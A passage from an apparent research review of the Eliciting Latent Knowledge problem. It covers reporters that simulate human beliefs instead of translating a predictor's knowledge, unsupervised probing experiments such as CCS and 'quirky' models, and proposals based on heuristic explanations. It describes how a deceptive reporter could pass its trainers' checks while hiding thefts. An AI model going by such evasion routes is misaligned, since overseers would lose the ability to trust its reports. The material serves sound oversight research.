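The translator can't change gradually, because it needs a whole new set of rules to find human concepts in the new mode, and it needs the same rules whether the weight is 1% or 90%.

In the following example, ignoring the new mode adds $0.1w$ to the loss on the reporter's answers, and every million bits of change adds 0.01 to the penalty. Simulating a person for the new mode takes 1 million bits, and translating the new mode takes 5 million.

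| Weight of the new mode | Ignore it | Add a human simulator | Add a translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.005** | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.020 | **0.01** | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.060 | **0.01** | 0.05 |

The reporter starts to simulate once the weight $w$ passes 10%. Translating the new mode is better than ignoring it only when $w$ is above 50%, and by then the simulator is already in place. Raising the weight in smaller steps makes no difference, because the extra length of the translator doesn't depend on $w$.

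The likely result is a mixed reporter, which translates the parts of the predictor's computation done in the old mode and simulates a person for the rest. It could answer honestly for a long time. But if the predictor used the new mode to predict the careful robber's actions, the reporter would tell the owner that the diamond was safe.

A builder might hope that useful intermediate modes exist even if they aren't obvious. A predictor that used both modes would benefit from learning to convert between them. It could simulate most of the Game of Life with gliders and convert them into cells wherever it needed more detail. The reporter might then be able to reuse this conversion, which would make the honest update much shorter.

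The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the hard cases are those in which translation is more complicated than either mode of prediction. If each mode takes 500,000 bits and converting between them takes 5,000,000, the predictor may gain more by spending the 5,000,000 bits on the new mode until it no longer needs the old one. The breaker has to assume that the new mode appears fully formed and that converting is a poor use of the predictor's parameters. Neither assumption was on ARC's original list, so these entries won prizes. ARC did not question whether this case was computationally feasible, although it had questioned this for compression and for messages hidden in the choice of a story.

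One reader suggested changing the sequence so that each new model translates the activations of one predictor into those of the slightly weaker predictor before it. Only the weakest predictor would then need a reporter that answers people's questions. A bad translator in the middle of this chain would have to simulate the previous predictor, which is almost as complicated as the current one, so it would save far less than it would by simulating a person. The trainers could also check the translator against the previous predictor's activations. But a fact can reach the owner only if every predictor along the way can represent it. The reader also noted that the chain could fail if one predictor used much more complexity than its predecessor, because simulating the predecessor might then be simpler than translating into its terms.

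## What tests on trained language models show

The arguments for and against these repairs concern predictors that nobody has built. Since 2022, several groups have tried to extract knowledge from existing language models, mostly with linear probes. A linear probe is a very small reporter that multiplies each of the model's internal values (its activations) by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Such experiments can show that a method works on particular models and questions, but not that it works in every case, which is what ARC asks for. A failure can still serve as a counterexample. Nobody designed these experiments to test penalties on length or running time, so they give only indirect evidence about those penalties.

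### A probe trained without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without using labeled answers. They reasoned that truth follows rules that few other features of a text follow. For instance, if a statement is true, its negation is false.

From a question such as "Are cats mammals?" they make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model reads both, and the probe uses the activations to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they first subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Training then minimizes the average over all questions of

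$$\ell_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own, this term would let the probe output 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. Some invented values show how the terms work together.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
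| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | **0.01** |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | **0.01** |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the right answers.

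"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt than the accuracy of direct answers did.

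The interesting case for eliciting latent knowledge is a model whose output is wrong although its activations contain the right answer. Burns and colleagues tried to create one by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on the accuracy of most models, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like knowledge that the model has but doesn't output. However, they found that the models behaved much the same when the preceding answers were correct, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy merely by being unusual. They did not test deceptive models.

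### Other features with the same loss

CCS resembles ARC's consistency penalty, but it checks only whether two answers to one question are consistent with each other. A human simulator passes this check easily, because someone who is 99% sure the diamond is in the room is 1% sure it isn't, whether or not a thief has taken it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a much more general result. Take any feature $h$ that has the value 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

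$$\ell_{\text{CCS}} = \big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

There are $2^{100}$ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and every one of them has a perfect loss. A further theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Replacing any probe's two probabilities with one minus each, on any chosen questions, leaves this loss unchanged. So for any probe there is another that gives arbitrary answers and scores equally well.

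These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any of the $2^{100}$ labellings of 100 questions, though it could not fit most labellings if there were many times more questions than weights. The feature it picks up depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no reason why that feature should be truth.

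Their experiments show that it often isn't. They asked whether each film review was positive, then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the question. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when it was added. Two simple clustering methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did CCS in many of its runs. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

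In a less artificial version, the prompt included a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This is close to ARC's bad reporter, which reports what somebody believes instead of what is true. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

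In another version of the experiment, Alice doesn't state an opinion about the text being classified. In the examples, she gets the topic of a text right, except that she always gives a wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about new companies, as Alice would, but stayed accurate on other topics. The clustering methods mostly kept giving the right topic. A matching word can't explain the CCS result, so it is better evidence that a probe can pick up a character's view.

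A probe trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer and the failure was in selecting it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency rules won't help much, because representing what various groups and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can satisfy the same rules.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove distracting features. Their method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average, which largely removes a feature like "Banana" or "Shed" that splits the texts into two clusters. But they acknowledge that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either.

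### Models that err when Bob is present

Testing whether a probe tracks truth or something else requires a model that reliably gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve datasets. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, when checking addition with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it would reject $32 + 45 = 77$ and accept $32 + 45 = 87$.

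They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the model's output always matches the truth, so a probe could learn to predict either. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the bad probe predicts the model's output instead of what a person will believe.

They measured performance by the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is chance. If this number is $A$ for the probe, $A_{\text{floor}}$ for a probe that learned Bob's mistakes and $A_{\text{ceil}}$ for one that learned the truth in Alice's contexts, the share of the gap that the probe recovers is

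$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceil}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It was an ordinary supervised probe, trained on the same pairs of "Yes" and "No" texts as CCS but with correct labels.

In the harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

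| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on pairs of texts | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Clustering by principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Clustering by principal component | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The bottom two rows matter because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label. Here, including those questions made CCS much worse. Varying the wording of the questions for one of the models also cut the share that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best supervised probe only fell from 87% to 83%.

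The supervised probes' results depended heavily on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, but probes on late layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer on the kind of question it was trained on, a rule they could apply without looking at Bob's answers.

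Of these experiments, this one is the closest to testing ARC's penalty on depending on downstream values, which also prefers reporters that read earlier layers. The result suggests that this preference helps with current models, though that may be partly because of how the researchers made them. They adjusted models that could already answer the questions, changing as little as possible, so the wrong answer may have been a late addition to a correct computation. When they retrained the whole network instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76% on the same set of models. The experiment includes no case like the careful robber, where the model determines what people will believe before it determines what is true.

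Mallen and colleagues also penalized the squared weights of their logistic-regression probes, but they kept the penalty at 0.001 throughout, so the experiment can't show whether penalizing weight size favoured truth. Penalizing the number of parameters or operations would not favour truth. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe applied to a single text has 4,096 weights and one constant, whether it tracks the truth, Alice's opinion or the presence of a banana. All three probes also take the same time to run.

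### Labels from a model's own coherence

A probe reads activations, but one can also ask the model itself which set of answers belongs together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. If $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, its score is

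$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives the label, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, labelling everything "true" could get a very high score, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

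Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck with early mistakes. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

| Task | ICM | Training on provided labels | CCS |
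|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

Wen and colleagues were at first sceptical of results so close to those from training on real labels, and one of them reproduced the findings independently with different code. They also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

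How relevant this is to honest reporting depends on the task. For helpful replies, the "correct" answer in the test is the majority vote of four people, so a model that simulates people perfectly would score 100%. The misconceptions are more informative because they are false statements that many people believe. The blog posts are the most informative, because five human annotators scored only about 60%, and a method that merely reproduced their judgement could not have reached 79.7%.

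ICM fails when the model doesn't already connect the question with the intended concept. Wen and colleagues imagined somebody who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the better one is always the one that mentions it. They asked the model only which poem was better, so it could not have known about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Coherence can select among the concepts that are prominent in a model, but it can't identify which one the questioner has in mind.

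*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, connects this approach with the penalty on description length. It treats coherence, defined as the joint likelihood of the model's answers, as a regularizer. The logarithm of this likelihood is the negative of the answers' description length. For example, if a pretrained model gives a set of 100 labels a joint probability of $2^{-30}$, recording them with the model's help takes 30 bits. ICM's score is similar, but it is computed by predicting each label from all the others, not only from those before it.

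But this is the length of the answers, whereas ARC's penalty applies to the length of the reporter. This approach has a similar weakness, since a model trained on human writing may find a consistent set of human beliefs as easy to predict as a consistent set of truths. If all the vault staff believed the diamond was safe, labels that matched their beliefs would be very coherent.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

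Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because the usual datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, contain equal numbers of true and false statements, and ask only questions that the model can answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, clustering, probes trained on easy questions, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples.

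Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers attribute the difference to agreement being more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense.

A similar pattern appeared in a test where nothing was planted. The test used political statements, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, with the two labels unrelated. Nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate. Only combinations of many clustering probes avoided this.

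The tests with unbalanced data are just as worrying for someone guarding a vault, because most of the episodes there will be safe too. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were harmless, and then tested how well they picked out malicious ones. Only one method scored above 0.75, on the same scale as for Bob's questions, where 0.5 is chance. It was a probe trained on simple labelled comparisons of numbers instead of the commands. It scored 0.87 with a language model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

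One of their combined methods has almost the form of ARC's regularized loss. It trains a probe on a weighted sum of two terms, the ordinary loss on easy questions with labels and the CCS loss on hard questions without them:

$$L_{\text{easy}}(r) + \lambda\, R_{\text{CCS}}(r)$$

The hope was that the hard questions would show which concepts are prominent and the easy questions would rule out irrelevant concepts. This combination and others sometimes did better than the separate methods, but none was reliable. The result counts against this particular penalty, which checks only a statement and its negation. ARC's tests of many answers across many episodes are much stronger, and Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency checks among the ideas they didn't try. They also left out methods that retrain the language model, so their results don't directly cover ICM.

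They warn that failures of this kind may go undetected. People would use such a method where they have no correct answers to check against, for instance to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways nobody would notice. Good results on school maths would then lead them to trust a probe that tracks something other than what the model knows.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Trainers often know their feedback is poor. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, therefore add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training, hoping the model will behave as this evaluator would want.

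In one experiment, they trained a model on slanted political articles, each labeled with its slant, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". When they asked the model for "unbiased" writing, an automated judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with randomly shuffled labels. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore prevented some of the damage from the slanted articles but didn't make the model more even-handed than the original. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the articles, and the researchers call the result directional.

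The other experiment used sums of one-digit numbers. A user proposes an answer, and the model judges whether it is right. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ measures how suggestible the evaluator is. In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt revealed it. With the label set to 0% suggestibility, the model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The average improvement was large, but the method failed in three of the nine runs.

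Harris and colleagues present the method as a way to elicit a model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator. But the arithmetic task is much easier than the vault. In the half of the training range where $s$ is below 1, the model already scores higher by correcting the user than by agreeing. The difference is 0.2 at $s = 0.8$ and 0.5 at $s = 0.5$. A label of 0% continues a trend that is plain in the training data.

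No evaluator the trainers can rely on would notice the hardest thefts from the vault, so Christiano and colleagues' objection to better-informed labellers applies here too. A model could learn from the labels to simulate people of different ability. Given the label "perfect evaluator", it could simulate the most careful person possible, who would still miss a trick that no human understands. Extrapolating from weak evaluators to strong ones doesn't determine whether the model will respond to that label as this simulator or as the direct translator.

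### Predictors with concepts that people lack

The successes all come from models trained on human writing. Such a model has to represent what people mean by "capital city" or "positive review" to predict the next word. A reporter may therefore need only a direction in the activations to find the truth about these things, which would make the direct translator as short as a reporter can reasonably be. ARC's hard cases involve predictors that don't represent human concepts so directly, such as one that tracks what occupies each point in space and has no variable for a diamond. Recovering 75% of the gap on Bob's questions is not evidence about how long the direct translator would be in those cases, or whether a penalty would favour it.

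Experimenters also have to know the right answers to score a method. Mallen and colleagues therefore withhold known answers from the probe and treat questions as hard even though people can check them. This is a sensible test of whether a reporter generalizes from easy questions to harder ones. But in ARC's worst case, the reporter must also generalize to situations where the predictor relies on facts that no person knows, and a human simulator starts giving wrong answers only in those situations.

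An experiment in a toy world could come closer to that case. A researcher could train a predictor on individual cells in the Game of Life, let simulated observers see only counts over large blocks, and train reporters on the questions those observers answer correctly. The researcher would know the true position of every object and could enlarge the objects step by step to see when a penalty on length or time stopped selecting the direct translator. If the penalty still selected the translator at every size tested, that would cast doubt on the counterexample's assumptions for networks of that kind, though the breaker could still choose a larger object.

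## Approaches left without a clear counterexample, and a 2026 impossibility result

Every penalty so far must give the direct translator a better score than any bad reporter. In 2021, besides the plan to describe each concept by a few facts, Christiano and colleagues favoured two approaches that don't have this requirement. One tries to extract a direct translator from inside a bad reporter, and the other examines why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. They described both as more complex and less concrete than the penalties, but knew of no clear counterexample to either.

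### Extracting a translator from a bad reporter

The reporter that defeats the penalty on downstream values translates honestly in some episodes. The penalty has therefore forced training to find the honest translation, or at least information from which the reporter can work it out. The wrong answers come from a shortcut that the reporter also uses.

If the trainers knew the shortcut, they could remove it. Write $t$ for a candidate translation, meaning a rule for reading the predictor's values, and $h$ for the shortcut. The trainers would search for the $t$ that minimizes

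$$L_\lambda(t + h)$$

and afterwards answer questions with $t$ alone. Supplying $h$ during the search removes the bad reporter's advantage, because every candidate now has the same shortcut.

This example uses the invented steps from before, with a shortcut that answers yes as soon as it is certain that nobody will notice a theft, and a camera that freezes in 1% of training episodes. An honest translation combined with the shortcut needs 10 steps in the frozen episodes and 50 in the others, an average of 49.6. A human simulation that waits for the video, combined with the same shortcut, needs 10 steps in the frozen episodes and 100 in the others, an average of 99.1. The search therefore selects the honest translation. Without the shortcut, this translation reports the careful robber's theft at step 50.

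In general nobody knows the shortcuts in advance, because they depend on the predictor, the human's model and the training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested using imitative generalization, in which a search looks for information that people can use. In its earlier role it helped people forecast footage. Here a person with AI assistants takes the reporter's place in the penalized training:

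1. The search proposes a package of information, which might contain a rule for finding diamonds in the latent state and several shortcuts.
2. The assisted person uses the package to get the lowest total loss she can, including the penalty.
3. The search changes the package until it finds nothing that would help her do better.
4. The trainers ask her to use the same package to give the best answers she can, without regard to the score.

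The last step matters most because a person who has learned how to score well can still decide to tell the truth, whereas gradient descent produces a reporter that does whatever scored well in training.

For this to work, the penalty must be good enough that the best-scoring strategies include direct translation. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties that far. They were most hopeful about combining the penalties on computation time and downstream values with consistency checks. Even with a penalty that good, a reporter may translate only what it needs. If it only ever reads which software weakness an operator exploited, the trainers will extract a rule for software weaknesses and nothing about diamonds.

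The search must also be at least as good as gradient descent at finding tricks that lower the loss. A person's existing knowledge of the world helps with this. But the package has to be in a form she can use, and producing it may take more computation than building the same tricks directly into a network. If the method needs much more computation as a result, it fails ARC's requirement that honesty add only a little to the computation used in training.

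The earlier objection to imitative generalization could also apply again at the last step. Suppose the package contains the rule "answer yes if the 38th and 187th values are equal". This rule might detect diamonds, or it might detect situations in which nobody will suspect a theft. In either case it would give the approved answers in training, so the person can't tell from her score whether to keep it. She needs to understand more about the predictor's values, and the proposal relies on the search to provide that understanding.

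Christiano and colleagues saw a close connection with learned optimization, a problem they had set aside. It arises when a trained model itself learns or searches for something. For example, a predictor that has identified the objects in the vault might train a small model of its own to forecast how they will interact. This inner model also has latent knowledge, and the reporter may have to train an inner reporter to get at it. But the reporter can satisfy the trainers just as well by training the inner reporter to give the answers a person would give. Imitative generalization might help by showing people where the inner model is, so that they could apply an honest training method to it themselves.

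They had little idea how hard it would be to translate between two models of the world, and were unsure whether this made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge. They thought their penalties might already be close to solving the translation problem, with most of the remaining trouble coming from reporters that search for ways to score well.

### Why a reporter's answers fit together

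People know many regularities, such as that dropped objects usually fall. A predictor that forecasts well must contain some structure that corresponds to this regularity, and the direct translator's answers fit the regularity because the translator exposes that structure. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story in which objects fall, and because the footage shows the patterns people expect. Both reporters are consistent, but for different reasons, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the loss to depend on the reason. This was probably the approach they were most excited about in 2021, although they admitted they had no good account of what a reason is or how to use one.

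They expected such a loss to be hard for a bad reporter to cheat. If the reporter discovers a clever new way to seem consistent, the explanation will often be its own reasoning about what the trainers expect, not a fact about the predictor.

A reason here means, roughly, a way to verify that a predictor and reporter together probably have some property. Suppose people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. The crudest reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many episodes and checking the answers. A much shorter reason exists if the predictor has one neuron for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and another for the same thing at 11 minutes, with a large weight between them. The trainers might still have to verify some background facts, such as how active each neuron usually is.

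Christiano and colleagues also considered more specific definitions of a reason, such as a chain of local relationships that together explain a larger one. For instance, one could explain why two programs give the same output by matching up their intermediate results until the agreement is obvious. "Just because" is the extreme case, in which only the computation as a whole matches.

Alternatively, reasons might be about conditional independence. In both the predictor's model and the human's, the diamond's position at 10:02 might depend on its position at 10:00 only through its position at 10:01. Matching the parts of each model that produce this pattern would explain why their answers agree. Or a reason might pick out relationships that hold whatever episodes the trainers use, not just for typical ones. Christiano and colleagues thought very few relevant relationships hold universally, but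 some might be robust in this weaker sense.

Whatever the definition, the trainers would search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and could then penalize the reason. The simplest penalty would favour short reasons. The translator's consistency should follow in a few steps from the predictor's structure. The simulator should need a longer reason, which has to explain from the predictor why the footage has its regularities and then show that a search for human stories about such footage will find consistent ones. Another penalty could favour reasons that trace consistency to the predictor rather than the reporter. This penalty would be closer to the original intuition, but nobody knew how to define it.

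They thought a third use might be better founded philosophically. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the human and the predictor are reasoning about the same world and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. If the trainers find a reason $\rho$ for the reporter's consistency, they can treat it as evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \rho)}{P(\text{not } H \mid \rho)} = \frac{P(\rho \mid H)}{P(\rho \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

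Suppose about one in $2^{20}$ candidate reporters, or one in a million, matches the two models correctly. If a reason is $2^{30}$ times as likely to turn up for a correct reporter as for a random one, the odds that a reporter with that reason is correct become $2^{10}$, or about a thousand to one. The trainers would notice that the human simulator searches for consistent stories and that it would find some even if it matched nothing correctly. Its consistency is therefore about as likely whether or not it is correct, and the odds stay at about one in a million.

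This approach might also resist the obfuscation that defeated several entries in the 2022 contest. Those entries required trainers to find a human model hidden inside a reporter. Here the reporter needs a good reason to score well, and a thoroughly obfuscated simulator may have no better reason than "just because". But if the predictor is messy, the direct translator may not have a short reason either. Without a definition of a reason, neither a builder nor a breaker can work out which reporter would score better.

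### Arguments that are weaker than proofs

To penalize reasons, the trainers need a rule for which ones are valid and how much they explain. Mathematical proof is too strict, because few interesting facts about a large network's behaviour are likely to have proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for a more permissive standard in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When the paper appeared, the Alignment Research Center called the paper's subject an open problem "currently central to our approach" to eliciting latent knowledge.

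The paper starts from the way mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. A random number up to $N$ is prime with a probability of about $1/\ln N$. Nobody can calculate how often both $x$ and $x+2$ are prime, but if the two events are treated as independent, there should be about

$$\frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}$$

such pairs up to $N$. This is the presumption of independence. In the absence of any known connection between two quantities, one multiplies their separate averages, and revises the result if somebody finds a connection. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, until one notices that one of them is always even. For $x$ and $x+2$, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

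Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that does this in general, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess. They listed six properties that it should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It accepts proofs, so that nobody can prove a quantity is positive and still get a negative estimate.
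- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- The order of the arguments and any repetition make no difference.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six.

This relates to honest reporting because a predictor, a reporter and a consistency check together form one large computation that outputs "consistent" or "inconsistent". A reason for consistency would be an argument that explains why the output is so often "consistent". As a simpler test, Christiano and colleagues proposed estimating how often a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on random inputs.

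In their small example, the output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is on, and the usual rules give each gate a 3/8 chance of being on. If the gates were independent, the output would be 1 with probability $2 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac58 = \tfrac{30}{64}$, or about 47%. But the gates share an input and tend to be on together, so the true probability is 25%. A good estimator should start at 47% and lower its estimate when somebody points out the shared input.

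Running the circuit on all eight possible inputs would also give 25%. But Christiano and colleagues thought that analyzing the circuit's structure reveals something about *why* the figure is 25%, although they couldn't make this distinction precise. Structural analysis can also be much faster than sampling for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of $2^{-256}$ from $2^{-512}$ by sampling would take about $2^{256}$ samples.

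Their best attempt at an estimator keeps track of selected correlations and sets the others to zero. It has every property on the list except acceptance of proofs. Suppose three quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ and $Z$. If the estimator doesn't track the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, it gives

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[(X-2Y+Z)^2\big] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 2 \times 0 = -1.2$$

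although a square can't have a negative average. A more sensible guess for the missing covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which raises the result to 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to make such guesses efficiently when the missing information involves more than two quantities at a time.

A further difficulty, which matters more for training, is that valid heuristic arguments can lead away from the truth, unlike valid proofs. Suppose there are 300 unknown numbers, of which 100 are $+2$ and 200 are $-1$, so their sum is 0. The estimator treats each number as 0 until an argument reveals its value. Someone who reveals only the positive numbers can push the estimate up to 200.

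Letting two sides take turns doesn't solve this. If one side always reveals a $+2$ and the other always reveals a $-1$, the estimate is 50 after 50 turns each and 100 after 100 turns each. It returns to 0 only as the second side reveals the remaining numbers. Christiano and colleagues give a version with infinitely many terms, in which the estimate grows without limit although the true sum is finite.

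A training process that searches for a reporter and an argument together would select arguments because they make the reporter look good, which is similar to revealing only the positive numbers. So even an estimator with all six properties might not be safe to use as a penalty, unless something limited how selectively the search could choose arguments.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has continued to work on explaining a network's behaviour from its structure. The conjecture about typical outputs in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* developed from the comparison between circuits and samples. It seems a more tractable aim than an estimator for all of mathematics. But an accurate estimate of a typical output isn't enough for the vault's owner to tell whether a reporter is honest. Somebody would still have to turn explanations into a score that favours the translator.

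### The forecasts of 2021

In a 2021 report with colleagues, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the group's picture qualitatively. His co-authors' views differed, but the group hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand clearly what made it difficult.

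They had some grounds for this. At first they had thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that preferred the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their penalties seemed able to handle the simplest form of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones. They expected rapid, incremental progress, and thought that if they did get stuck, the problem would look very different by then.

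The 2022 contest produced many proposals but no solution. The paper on the presumption of independence, published that November, turned part of a vague approach into a well-defined mathematical problem but left that problem open. It provided neither a solution to eliciting latent knowledge nor a clear explanation of why none exists. The paper looks more like a change of direction than the major progress to which Christiano gave a 25% chance, though someone convinced that reasons are the right approach could judge it more generously.

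Christiano's 50% forecast is still unresolved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., June 2026) treats the problem as open and offers no solution. Its theorem applies to a narrower set of methods than the title implies, so it does not show that the more pessimistic half of the forecast was right.

### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe the training situation with a causal influence diagram. Like a Bayes net, it consists of variables and arrows, but some of the variables are an agent's decisions and some are utilities, which measure how well the agent has done. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

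In their main example, an AI system sees a question $Q$ about the weather and three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and gives an answer $D$. Whether the sun was shining ($Y$) influences the measurements, but there is no arrow from $Y$ to $D$ because the system doesn't observe $Y$. There is also no arrow from $Y$ to the utility $U$, because the developers don't observe the sunshine and so can't base their feedback on it directly.

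A variable is latent for a decision if it has no arrow into that decision, so the same variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that are latent for the person asking. The AI may observe these variables or just be better at inferring them. For example, a drone's operator can receive the same laser measurements as the drone and not know what objects they show.

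Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the world, $\mathcal{M}^*$, from the agent's own model, $\mathcal{M}^A$. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the agent's best guess. If $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for everything the agent observes when it answers, then the answer $D = y$ is honest when, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

$$P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

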